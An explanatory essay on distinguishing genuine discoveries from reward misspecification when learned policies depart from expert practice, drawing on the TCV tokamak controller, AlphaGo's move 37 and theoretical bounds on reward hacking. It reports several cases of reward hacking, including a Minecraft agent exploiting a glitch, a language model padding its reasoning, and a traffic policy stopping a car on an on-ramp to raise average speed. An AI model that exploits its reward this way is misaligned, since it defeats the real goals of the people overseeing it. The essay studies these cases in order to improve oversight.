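# Telling Discovery from Reward Misspecification When an AI System Departs from Expert Practice

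## Why would an optimizer act differently from experts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. Its builders choose the score, and the system learns its behaviour through training. Sometimes it behaves in a way that no careful practitioner would choose. It may have found something practitioners missed, or it may be exploiting a mistake in the score, the data or the test. The two can look alike from outside, and in at least one case both were true.

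Fusion researchers use tokamaks, ring-shaped vessels in which magnetic coils hold a hot, electrically charged gas, the plasma, away from the walls. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that, after training in a simulator, controlled all 19 coils of the TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network read the machine's magnetic sensors and set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second. In conventional control, engineers compute coil currents in advance, then build separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape, and tune each loop so that it does not disturb the others.

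*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account that Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project at the AI company DeepMind, gave to an interviewer. The first learned controller to keep a plasma stable for two seconds did so with coils that had a different purpose. The physicists in Lausanne, who had not thought a neural network could do it at all, agreed that the control strategy was new. But they asked DeepMind not to use it again, because it put the machine under mechanical strain and they feared that something would eventually break. The team retrained the controller without those coils, and the new version held the plasma without the strain. The physicists had objected only to that strategy, and work on learned control continued. *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues) reports a test of such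 a controller on another tokamak, DIII-D.

This is one participant's recollection, and it does not name the coils, but other accounts broadly support it. Degrave and colleagues note that their controllers mixed two groups of coils to drive the plasma current, while existing designs keep the groups strictly apart. Federico Felici of the Lausanne team made a similar remark in Live Science's *Nuclear fusion is one step closer with new AI breakthrough*. It is unclear whether these were the coils that worried the physicists.

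### The terms, in the tokamak's case

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. The network in Lausanne was a learned policy, meaning one found by training. Expert practice is what skilled people do in the same situations, and it can also be treated as a policy. Here it was the division of labour among coils that engineers had refined over years. The true objective is what the people responsible want, whether or not anyone has written it down. In Lausanne they wanted a steady plasma of the right shape, in a machine that would keep working. An overseer decides whether to follow the learned policy's choice. The physicists acted as overseers when they asked for the strategy to stop.

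The proxy reward is the measurable score that stands in for the true objective during training. The tokamak software scored each goal from 0 to 1 based on the gap between the target and the simulated value, then combined the scores into one number, scaled so that a perfect second of control earned 100. A run that broke certain limits, such as those on coil current, ended early with a large penalty. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) lists 18 components of this reward. Most describe the plasma, such as its current, position and outline. A few concern the machine, such as the difference in current between two of the coils and a penalty for voltages out of bounds. None is named for mechanical strain, though the electrical limits may have restrained it a little.

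Reward misspecification is a mismatch of this kind between the proxy reward and the true objective. It can happen even when the designers are careful. Degrave and colleagues recommend a reward that is "minimally specified", so that the algorithm has as much freedom as possible in how it reaches the outcome. The new strategies come from that freedom, but it also means that training may sacrifice anything the designers left out of the reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. The tokamak strategy does not fit that definition neatly, because it served half of the objective (a steady plasma) at the expense of the other half (an intact machine).

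Optimizers often have a further defence for strange behaviour, which is that it pays off later. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by much the same team, write the aim of training as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

The optimizer looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total of discounted rewards over a run that ends at step $T$, where $r_0$ is the reward at the first step and $r_1$ the reward at the next. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count less unless $\gamma$ is 1. Because the total covers the whole run, a policy can do badly early on and still score highest. For example, a controller might let the plasma's outline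 drift early on to keep its coil currents away from their limits later. This would be a long-horizon gain, a benefit that arrives only after many steps. Someone scoring the controller step by step would at first see only errors.

### Six sources of disagreement

A learned policy may depart from expert practice because it reaches the same goal in a better way, even when nothing in the reward formula is wrong. When Degrave and colleagues trained a controller to maintain only the plasma's position and current, it produced a squat plasma with no vertical instability, though nobody had specified that shape. Dharna and colleagues recall that the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with oversized bets that were not then part of top-level play. In the board game Go, AlphaGo's move 37 is the famous candidate for a better plan.

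Elongated plasmas, however, hold their heat better than squat ones, which is a good reason to tolerate their instability. A physicist who wants only a steady position and current should therefore welcome the squat plasma, while one who wanted good confinement but forgot to ask for it should consider it a failure. The plasma behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart by watching it.

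An optimizer may also disagree with experts because its reward omits a harm or an aim, as it omitted strain on the coils in the second physicist's case. *R$^2$PO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, reports a more mundane example. The training reward checked only that the markers around the model's reasoning and its answer were present, while the final evaluation allowed each marker only once. Late in training, the model began to print redundant blocks of reasoning, which the training reward did not penalize but which made the model fail the evaluation.

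Even with the right reward, an optimizer can learn the wrong actions because training relies on estimates of future reward. The tokamak system had a second network, the critic, that predicted how much reward each action would eventually bring. Training pushed the policy toward actions the critic rated highly, so errors in those predictions could lead to wrong actions. Tracey and colleagues may have seen a mild case of this. When they started with a loose reward and tightened it during training, the average error in the plasma's outline was 0.490 cm in simulation, compared with 0.201 cm when the reward was strict from the start. They hypothesize that the critic's predictions lagged behind the changing reward.

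In practice, the expectation is an average over simulated runs. A flaw in the simulator, or in the device that measures success, passes into the policy. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) compared two controllers on the same task. In simulation, the one with the stricter reward had about half the error of the other, 0.178 cm against 0.350 cm. On the real tokamak it had more, 0.863 cm against 0.698 cm. The tokamak figures come from a single discharge for each controller, and the team suspects that the plasma's resistivity in the stricter one's run was near the edge of the range covered in training. Even so, they told fellow researchers to be careful about treating simulation results as truth. Game-playing agents provide many examples of flawed measurement, such as one that used a glitch in Minecraft's recipe book to collect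 the reward for items it had never made.

An optimizer may also act differently from an expert because it weighs risk or delay differently, even when nothing else differs between them. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A reward one hundredth of a second away therefore keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward a tenth of a second away keeps less than one part in 20,000. Metal fatigue over months of experiments would have counted for almost nothing, even if the reward had included it. Any claim that an optimizer is pursuing a long-term benefit should therefore be checked against its discount factor.

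Maximizing average reward can favour a controller that usually does slightly better but occasionally fails disastrously. Suppose that one controller always scores 98. A second scores 99 in 999 runs out of 1,000, but wrecks a coil in the remaining run and scores −100. The second averages 98.8, so training would favour it, although the people who have to replace the coil would prefer the first. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which control of the plasma is lost, and advise a separate protective system for any tokamak that cannot tolerate them.

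Finally, the experts may have information that the machine lacks. Images from the TCV tokamak's cameras were not available in real time, so the controller used only magnetic and electrical readings. The AI Clinician, which learned from hospital records to recommend sepsis treatment, had only the information in those records. Missing information is easy to confuse with a missing penalty in the reward, but the two need different fixes. Adding a strain gauge to the tokamak controller would not have changed its behavior unless the reward also fell as strain rose.

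### Why each source needs its own check

Several of these reasons can apply at once. The tokamak case involved at least three: a new plan that worked, a cost missing from the reward, and engineering knowledge that nobody had given the controller. Evidence about one reason may not settle the others. The steady plasma on the real machine showed that the strategy was not an artefact of the simulator, but not whether the coils would last.

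| Source of disagreement | A check that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Better plan for the same goal | Measure the outcome people want, by a route the training did not use |
| Cost or aim missing from the reward | Ask experts what they object to, and see whether the score registers it |
| Error in estimated value | Compare the estimate with what actually follows, or with an exact solution |
| Flaw in the simulator or measuring device | Repeat the test on the real system or with a different instrument |
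| Different attitude to risk or delay | Look at the worst runs as well as the average, and vary the discount factor |
| Information only the experts have | Compare what each side could observe when it chose |

It is easy to mistake faulty learning for a bad reward without checking whether the reward as written makes the behaviour optimal. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) presents a classroom tool in which a program learns to move about a simple simulated world that contains pits. If falling into a pit earns any reward above 7.774, the best policy is to head for the nearest pit and end the run there. With a reward of +20, the program learned to do this in all ten training runs, which is correct behaviour under a bad reward. In another setting, the program behaved in a way that looked identical, and the tool's developers at first took this for reward hacking too. But the reward as written did not make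 that behaviour the best available. The fault was in the learning, so rewriting the reward would have been the wrong fix.

They could tell the cases apart only by computing the best policy for the written reward and comparing it with the learned one. That takes about two minutes in a world this small. Nobody can compute the exact best policy for a tokamak or for Go, so an overseer has to rely on less direct evidence, including how experts react.

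### What expert caution is evidence of

When an expert refuses to copy an AI system, it is often hard to tell what the refusal is evidence of. Dharna and colleagues point out that experts rely on knowledge they seldom write down because it seems too obvious to mention, such as not running a machine at its breaking point. On this view, the physicists' alarm was a sign of the kind of risk that designers forget. Also, if everyone obeys a rule against a rare disaster, the disaster does not happen, and the records then contain no sign that anyone needed the rule.

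Other expert rules have weaker justifications. Engineers appear to have given different coils different jobs partly to keep separate feedback loops from interfering with one another. A single network has no separate loops, so that reason doesn't apply to it. But the rule "this coil does not do that job" is worded the same whether it prevents damage to the coil or only keeps the old feedback loops separate. Ambrogio Fasoli, who directs the Swiss Plasma Center, called the conventional systems "complex and not always necessarily optimized" in WIRED's report *DeepMind Has Trained an AI to Control Nuclear Fusion*.

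Fear of blame can have the same effect as habit. An engineer who damages a tokamak with an unorthodox setting will have to explain it, but one who gets a slightly worse plasma by using the orthodox setting won't, so engineers may be more cautious than the true objective warrants. Nothing in Riedmiller's account suggests that this influenced the physicists in Lausanne, though it would be hard to detect, because an engineer who fears blame can give the same advice as one who is well informed.

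Those physicists doubted that a neural network could do the job, and they were wrong. They also warned about strain, but nobody tested that warning because a proper test meant risking the machine. The warning still deserved more weight than the doubt because they identified a mechanism, mechanical load, that an engineer can estimate without breaking anything. Felici's December 2022 description of the simulation software includes a module that monitors limits on coil currents and forces, so at least some of what the reward left out could probably be calculated once someone thought to do it.

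## How much does a high score prove once a policy leaves expert practice?

A high score makes it more likely that a departure from expert practice is a real improvement, but less so if bad departures often score high too. The increase can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose that 1 departure in 10 is a real improvement, and that 90% of real improvements and 30% of other departures score high. Of 1,000 departures, 100 are real improvements, and 90 of those score high. The other 900 are not improvements, but 270 of them score high. So only 90 of the 360 high-scoring departures, or 25%, are real improvements.

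Further tests help if they are independent, meaning that a false departure that has passed one test is no likelier than any other false departure to pass the next (and the same goes for real ones). Each pass then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, which is 3. After $k$ passes,

$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{false})} = \frac{1}{9}\times 3^k$$

Two passes give even odds, or 50%. Three give 75%, and a fourth would give 90%.

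An overseer seldom knows these inputs well and has to assume them. In a field that experts have searched thoroughly, perhaps only 1 departure in 100 is real, and the probability that a departure is real would then be 21% after three passes. A stricter test can help more than repeating the same one. If a test passed only 3% of false departures, a single pass would raise the original 10% probability to 77%.

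### Tests that share a flaw

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because tests often rely on the same measure. Suppose that a quarter of false departures pass every test because they exploit a flaw in that measure, and the rest pass each test independently with probability 1 in 15. Overall, 30% of false departures still pass any single test, so after the first pass the probability that the departure is a discovery is 25%, as before. But a second pass raises it only to 26%, and after a third it falls to 24%.

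Each passed test lowers the probability that a departure is a real improvement, because real improvements fail one test in ten by bad luck, while departures that exploit the flaw never fail. After ten straight passes, that probability is 13%. In this example, a perfect record on one kind of test is mild evidence of exploitation.

Real tests fall somewhere between full independence and a wholly shared flaw, and language-model training offers some evidence of where. Developers often train a model on scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. One common defence against reward hacking is to combine several reward models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) compared such an ensemble with two other methods, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. The ensemble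 produced the largest gain on the proxy reward, from −0.29 to −0.17, and the smallest gain on the stand-in, from 15.97 to 16.12. The other two methods reached 16.32 and 16.51 on the stand-in. Shared errors among the ensemble's reward models would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not show that the models had such errors.

### The optimizer's curse

The 30% in the example applies to a false departure chosen without regard to its score, but an optimizer compares many actions and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value has been overestimated.

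Suppose that 25 actions are equally good and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 25 such errors averages 1.97 standard deviations, so the action with the highest estimate will appear, on average, about 20 points better than it is. If expert practice is just as good, and its value is known accurately from long experience, the overseer will see an improvement of about 20 points that does not exist. The gap grows slowly as the search widens, to about 25 points with 100 actions and 32 with 1,000. Investors who choose among many trading strategies by past returns face the same problem.

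The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others, but not by as much as the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and published new figures. With three equal options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With true values one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is still 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. In that second case the procedure picks the best option 73% of the time, so a score can be badly inflated even when the choice is right.

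These figures assume normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. Errors in a proxy reward can have heavier tails, meaning that nearly all are small but a few are enormous, as when the Minecraft agent found the glitch in the recipe book. Suppose that 99 estimates in 100 are exact and the other is 100 points too high or too low, with equal probability. The standard deviation is still 10 points. With 25 equally good actions, the average overestimate is only 12 points, less than for normal errors, because most searches contain no upward error. With 1,000 actions, at least one upward error is almost certain, and the optimizer will pick an action that has one. The average overestimate is then 99 points, compared with 32 for normal errors.

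Heavy tails also change how an overseer should read a very high score. With normal errors, a higher estimate always indicates a higher true value. In the heavy-tailed example, if true values differ by only a few points, an action that looks 100 points better is almost certainly a mistake.

The bias also builds up over long plans. A ten-step plan might offer three equally good options at each step, all leading to the same next situation, with an error of one point in the estimate for each option. Picking the option with the highest estimate adds 0.85 points of false value at every step, so the whole plan looks 8.5 points better than it is. This is a reason to be more suspicious of claimed long-term gains than of immediate ones.

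The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average. If true values vary with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ around a mean $m$, and errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, then the best guess at the true value behind an estimate $x$ is

$$m + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(x-m)$$

when both distributions are normal. With $\sigma_v = 5$ and $\sigma_e = 10$, the fraction is one fifth, and a 20-point lead becomes a 4-point lead. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, its author's 2007 paper on multilevel decision trees took much the same approach. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a newer version at Meta and found that it removed more bias than existing methods, even when the data substantially violated its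 assumptions.

Shrinkage works only if someone knows roughly how large the errors are. That is hard to know for a policy that has left expert practice, because the designers checked the proxy reward against familiar behaviour, and its errors may be much larger elsewhere.

### A guarantee that weakens with distance from expert practice

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this worry into their definition of reward hacking. Their definition starts from a base policy, which here can be expert practice or an imitation of it. They argue that a designer picks a proxy reward because it correlates with the true objective under the base policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys.

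To state the definition, write $s$ for a situation and $a$ for an action. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. Let $R$ be the true reward, meaning the true objective expressed as a number, and $\tilde R$ the proxy reward. The performance of a policy, $J(\pi,R)$, is the average of $R$ weighted by that policy's occupancy measure. A proxy qualifies if its correlation with the true reward, across the situations and actions of the base policy, is some positive number $r$. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

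$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

The correlation requirement excludes scores that never made sense, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Because the definition compares the result with the base policy, a mediocre result does not count as hacking. The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of reward hacking, since a policy that exploits a flaw but still outperforms the experts would not count. It also requires a single number for the true objective, so the tokamak strategy would count as hacking only if the physicists gave enough weight to wear on the coils.

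With this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, in units of the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. Let $g$ be its gain in proxy reward, in units of the proxy's own standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

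The term subtracted from $g$ is a penalty for leaving expert practice. It grows with $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

which averages, over what the new policy does, how many times more often it does each thing than the experts, minus one. The divergence is zero if both policies spend their time identically. If the new policy confines itself to half of what experts do, keeping the same proportions within that half, the divergence is 1. If it confines itself to one eleventh, the divergence is 10.

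If the proxy gain is 1 standard deviation and the correlation is 0.9, the lower bound on the true gain at a divergence of 1 is $(1-\sqrt{0.19})/0.9$, or about 0.63 standard deviations. The bound falls to zero at a divergence of $1/0.19$, or about 5.3, and to about −0.42 standard deviations at a divergence of 10. The proxy gain is the same in all three cases, so the overseer cannot tell from the score alone which one applies.

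A negative bound does not show that the policy is hacking. It means only that these numbers cannot rule hacking out. Liu and colleagues make this easier to see with a sharper formula. They consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and solve for the one that is worst for the new policy. In that worst case, the true gain $G$ is

$$r g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

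Changing the minus sign between the two terms to a plus gives the best case. The table below applies this to the same example.

| Chi-squared divergence | Original bound | Exact worst case | Exact best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 10 | −0.42 | −0.41 | 2.21 |

At a divergence of 10, the new policy could be 0.41 standard deviations worse than expert practice or 2.21 better. The sharper formula gives a higher guarantee when the policy stays close to expert practice, but the guarantee still reaches zero at the same divergence as with the original formula.

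Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the bound can miss an improvement entirely. In one instance of their construction, experts face a choice in two thirds of cases. They choose evenly between a good action, worth +1 on both the true reward and the proxy, and a bad one, worth −1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. In the remaining third they have no choice, and the outcome is worth 0 on the true reward and −1 on the proxy. The correlation between the true reward and the proxy is 0.5. Always taking the good action raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the bound for that policy is −0.60. No other policy in this example has a positive bound either.

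The correlation is hard to measure in practice because doing so requires the true reward, which nobody has written down. Liu and colleagues suggest having someone assign true values to a sample of the base policy's situations and actions, then computing a confidence interval for the correlation. With 50 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, so the divergence at which the guarantee in the example disappears could be anywhere from 3.2 to 8.9. If the people who assign the values also wrote the proxy, they may overlook a harm that they already left out of the proxy.

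The theorem does not apply to a policy that does something experts never do. Computing the divergence would require dividing by zero, and a correlation measured on expert behaviour does not limit the true reward of an action outside it, so such an action could be disastrous or excellent. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if such an action is the only way to improve on the experts, no policy that the theorem covers can earn a positive bound. An overseer therefore needs other evidence to judge the most original departures.

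### Traffic and insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their ideas in five simulated environments, including one for traffic and one for diabetes. In each, they trained policies on a flawed proxy and then scored them on a true reward not used in training.

The traffic simulation has a highway and an on-ramp where cars merge. The policy being trained controls a few of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. A policy that maximized the proxy learned to stop a car on the on-ramp and leave it there. Highway traffic no longer had to slow for merging cars, so average speed rose, but the cars stuck behind the stopped one never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the designers had little reason, based on ordinary traffic, to doubt average speed as a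 measure.

In the diabetes simulation, the policy sets insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritizes lowering the cost of insulin.

The researchers compared two penalties for keeping a policy near the base policy. One applies to differences in the actions the policy takes in each situation. The other applies to differences in occupancy, which also covers the situations the policy reaches. Both penalties in the table use the chi-squared divergence. The table gives the true reward in thousands, and values closer to zero are better. The figures for trained policies are medians over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

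| Policy | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In both environments, training on the proxy alone produced a policy far worse than the base policy, while adding the occupancy penalty produced one better than the base policy. The penalty on actions worked nearly as well in traffic but failed for glucose. A glucose policy can stay close to the base policy at every decision by giving only slightly less insulin, but the shortfalls add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

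A case from the paper's proofs shows how this can happen. Two policies differ only in one good situation, where one action leads permanently to a bad situation. Suppose the base policy takes that action 1% of the time and the new policy 2% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.99. The two policies choose with almost the same probabilities, but the share of discounted time spent in the good situation falls from a half to a third. An overseer who checks only how often a policy agrees with experts, decision by decision, could miss this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because its reply does not affect what it faces next.

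All five environments in these experiments came from earlier work on reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training so that hacking would occur when there was no penalty. We therefore cannot use the results to estimate how common reward hacking is, or as the starting probability in Bayes' rule.

The penalty also needed careful tuning. In traffic, the occupancy penalty gave −1.15 at its best strength but −54.35 at a quarter of that strength, almost as bad as having no penalty. For glucose, a penalty five times too strong gave −113.3, worse than the base policy. The researchers could choose the right strength because they could check against the true reward, which an overseer usually lacks.

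Staying close to expert practice can also mean giving up a discovery. In traffic and glucose, the occupancy penalty captured about 85% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. In a simulation of pandemic policy, where the proxy left out the political cost of decisions, the best penalized policy captured only about a fifth, improving from −12.26 to −10.24 when −2.65 was possible. The missing cost or the penalty itself could explain the shortfall, and the experiment does not separate the two.

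### Training against the worst case

Liu and colleagues use their formula for training as well as evaluation. They look for the policy with the best worst case across all the true rewards compatible with the assumed correlation. When that correlation is low, this penalizes divergence from the base policy much more heavily than the earlier method did. They also give more training to the network that estimates how much more often the new policy does something than the base policy does. They found that the earlier method undertrained this network, which let its policies stray into behaviour that the base policy never showed.

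In their traffic runs, which are not comparable with the figures above, the worst case improved from about 19,600 standard deviations below the base policy to 268 below it. On the actual true reward, the robust policy scored −750, compared with −1,004 for the base policy and −666 for the earlier method. Relative to the earlier method, it gave up some performance on that reward in exchange for protection in case the true reward had been different.

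Even a lower bound of −268 standard deviations guarantees very little. The robust policy's worst case was negative in all five environments, yet it beat the base policy on the true reward in every one. An overseer who required a positive bound would have rejected five real improvements.

The method is also sensitive to the correlation the designer assumes. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in traffic, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy better than the base. For glucose, only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 did. They choose the value that gives the best worst case, which does not require knowing the true reward. They found a good value in both environments this way, though for glucose they chose 0.9 when 0.8 would have given a better policy.

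A positive guarantee is possible if the designer knows more about the true reward. In a second version of their method, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with unknown weights. The worst case for the resulting policy was 0.20 standard deviations above the base policy in traffic and 0.65 above it in the pandemic simulation. But when they recomputed the worst case with the true reward's features, including commute time and political cost, which the proxy had left out, it fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic simulation.

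## How do we know that AlphaGo's move 37 was a discovery?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo, playing black, made a shoulder hit. This means placing a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it toward the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which by conventional wisdom gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

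In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of the DeepMind team in Seoul recalled that Go players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. A participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* said that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He resigned after move 211. Google, which owns DeepMind, reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move.

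### How the program reached the move

That figure describes people and not the quality of the move. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on about 30 million moves from games between strong amateurs, gave each possible move a probability that such a player would choose it. A second network, the value network, learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself to predict the winner from any position. A search procedure used both networks to play out thousands of possible continuations. In the version that DeepMind published two months before the match, each simulated game followed the move $a$ in position $s$ with the highest value of

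$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and $P$ is the policy network's probability. $N(s)$ counts the simulations that have passed through the position, $N(s,a)$ counts those that tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for human-looking moves that the search has not yet tried much. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

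Suppose that $c$ is 5, the position is even, and the search has run 10,000 simulations. A familiar move with a probability of 30% has received 6,000 of them, so its bonus is down to 0.025. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.05, so the search will try it if the two moves otherwise look equal. If the results are good, $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning to the move. The model of human play therefore delays the search from trying an unlikely move but doesn't prevent it.

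About 325 points on the board were empty when AlphaGo chose move 37. Human players concentrate on a handful of moves, so a human was probably just as unlikely to play many of the other points, and most of those moves would have been blunders. AlphaGo chose move 37 because of its estimated value, but picking the move with the highest estimate favors moves whose value has been overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The estimate therefore cannot establish whether the move was good.

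### What winning can prove

One of the usual suspicions, that the training reward differs from the true objective, does not apply to AlphaGo, at least for anyone who wanted it to win and did not mind how. As Dean notes, there is a single reward at the end of the game, for winning or losing, and the rules determine who has won. The tokamak's reward left out wear on the coils, but a move in Go cannot cause any damage that is left out of the result.

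Sometimes the experts, rather than AlphaGo, relied on a proxy for winning. Commentators often judge a position by how many points one side is ahead, while AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Later in the same game, its move 167 looked to commentators like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a chance, but the professional An Younggil suggested that such slack moves might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

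A correct reward still does not guarantee a correct move, because the value network can be wrong about who is winning. The result of one game is also weak evidence about any one of its moves. Suppose that AlphaGo would go on to beat Lee 82% of the time if move 37 was good and 78% of the time if it was a mistake. A win then multiplies the odds that the move was good by 82/78, or about 1.05. In comments published the same day in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), Yoo Changhyuk, another professional, attributed the defeat to mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time.

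Replaying the position many times would be much better evidence. Telling an 82% win rate from a 78% one with reasonable confidence takes about 800 games from each position being compared. A program can play that many, though no professional could, and losing games of Go harms nobody.

### What stronger programs make of the move

KataGo is a freely available program, much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, that professionals and researchers use to analyse games. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would first have made one other exchange of moves and then played the same shoulder hit. *what was so great about move 37*, by KataGo's main developer, reports that a recent version of the network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, so it is an ordinary candidate for a program trained on its own games. However, the evaluation of the position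 hardly changes over that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good.

If KataGo's analysis is right, move 37 was one of several good moves and did not decide the game. This is a smaller claim than the one usually made. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* calls the move pivotal and credits it with helping to win the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a study that taught the later program's chess ideas to grandmasters, calls the move exceptionally strong and treats it as knowledge that only machines had. AlphaGo found that the rule against fifth-line shoulder hits was too broad. That still counts as a discovery, because professionals had been ruling out a good move without examining it.

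KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could give a real explanation of why move 37 works. The move sets up no critical fight that a player could calculate. Its value depends on whether the resulting shapes prove useful over the next 50 to 100 moves, and professionals in 2016 did not have the intuition that they would. Experts could therefore hardly have checked its value by reading ahead at the board.

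KataGo's favorable evaluation of the move is not a fully independent test, because KataGo, like AlphaGo, combines a policy network, a value network and search, and learns from its own games. One reason to trust its evaluations anyway is that it beats people by relying on them. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, a leading Korean professional, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone handicap, which Lantz, in *go lives*, describes as roughly one extra move at the start.

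### What professionals learned

Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge. He also says that DeepMind trained a later version, AlphaGo Zero, from the rules alone, with no human games. Over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. The rediscovery is evidence for the human sequences as well as for the program, since people and the program reached the same moves by very different routes. AlphaGo Zero's match results also support its departures from human play. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0.

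Players copy winners, so adoption alone could reflect fashion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tried to measure whether human play had improved. They analyzed 5.86 million moves, drawn from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the human's choice with KataGo's. A move scores 100 if it gives the same chance of winning as KataGo's choice, and loses one point for each percentage point below that.

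Move quality was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their records. They compared these novel moves with familiar ones, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The table shows average move quality, in points, relative to familiar moves played before AI.

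| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, professionals' novel moves were usually a little worse than familiar ones, so the profession's distrust of strange moves was reasonable on average. Novel moves have since improved by about 1.1 points and are now almost as good as familiar ones. Even now, novelty alone is no reason to think a professional's move is better.

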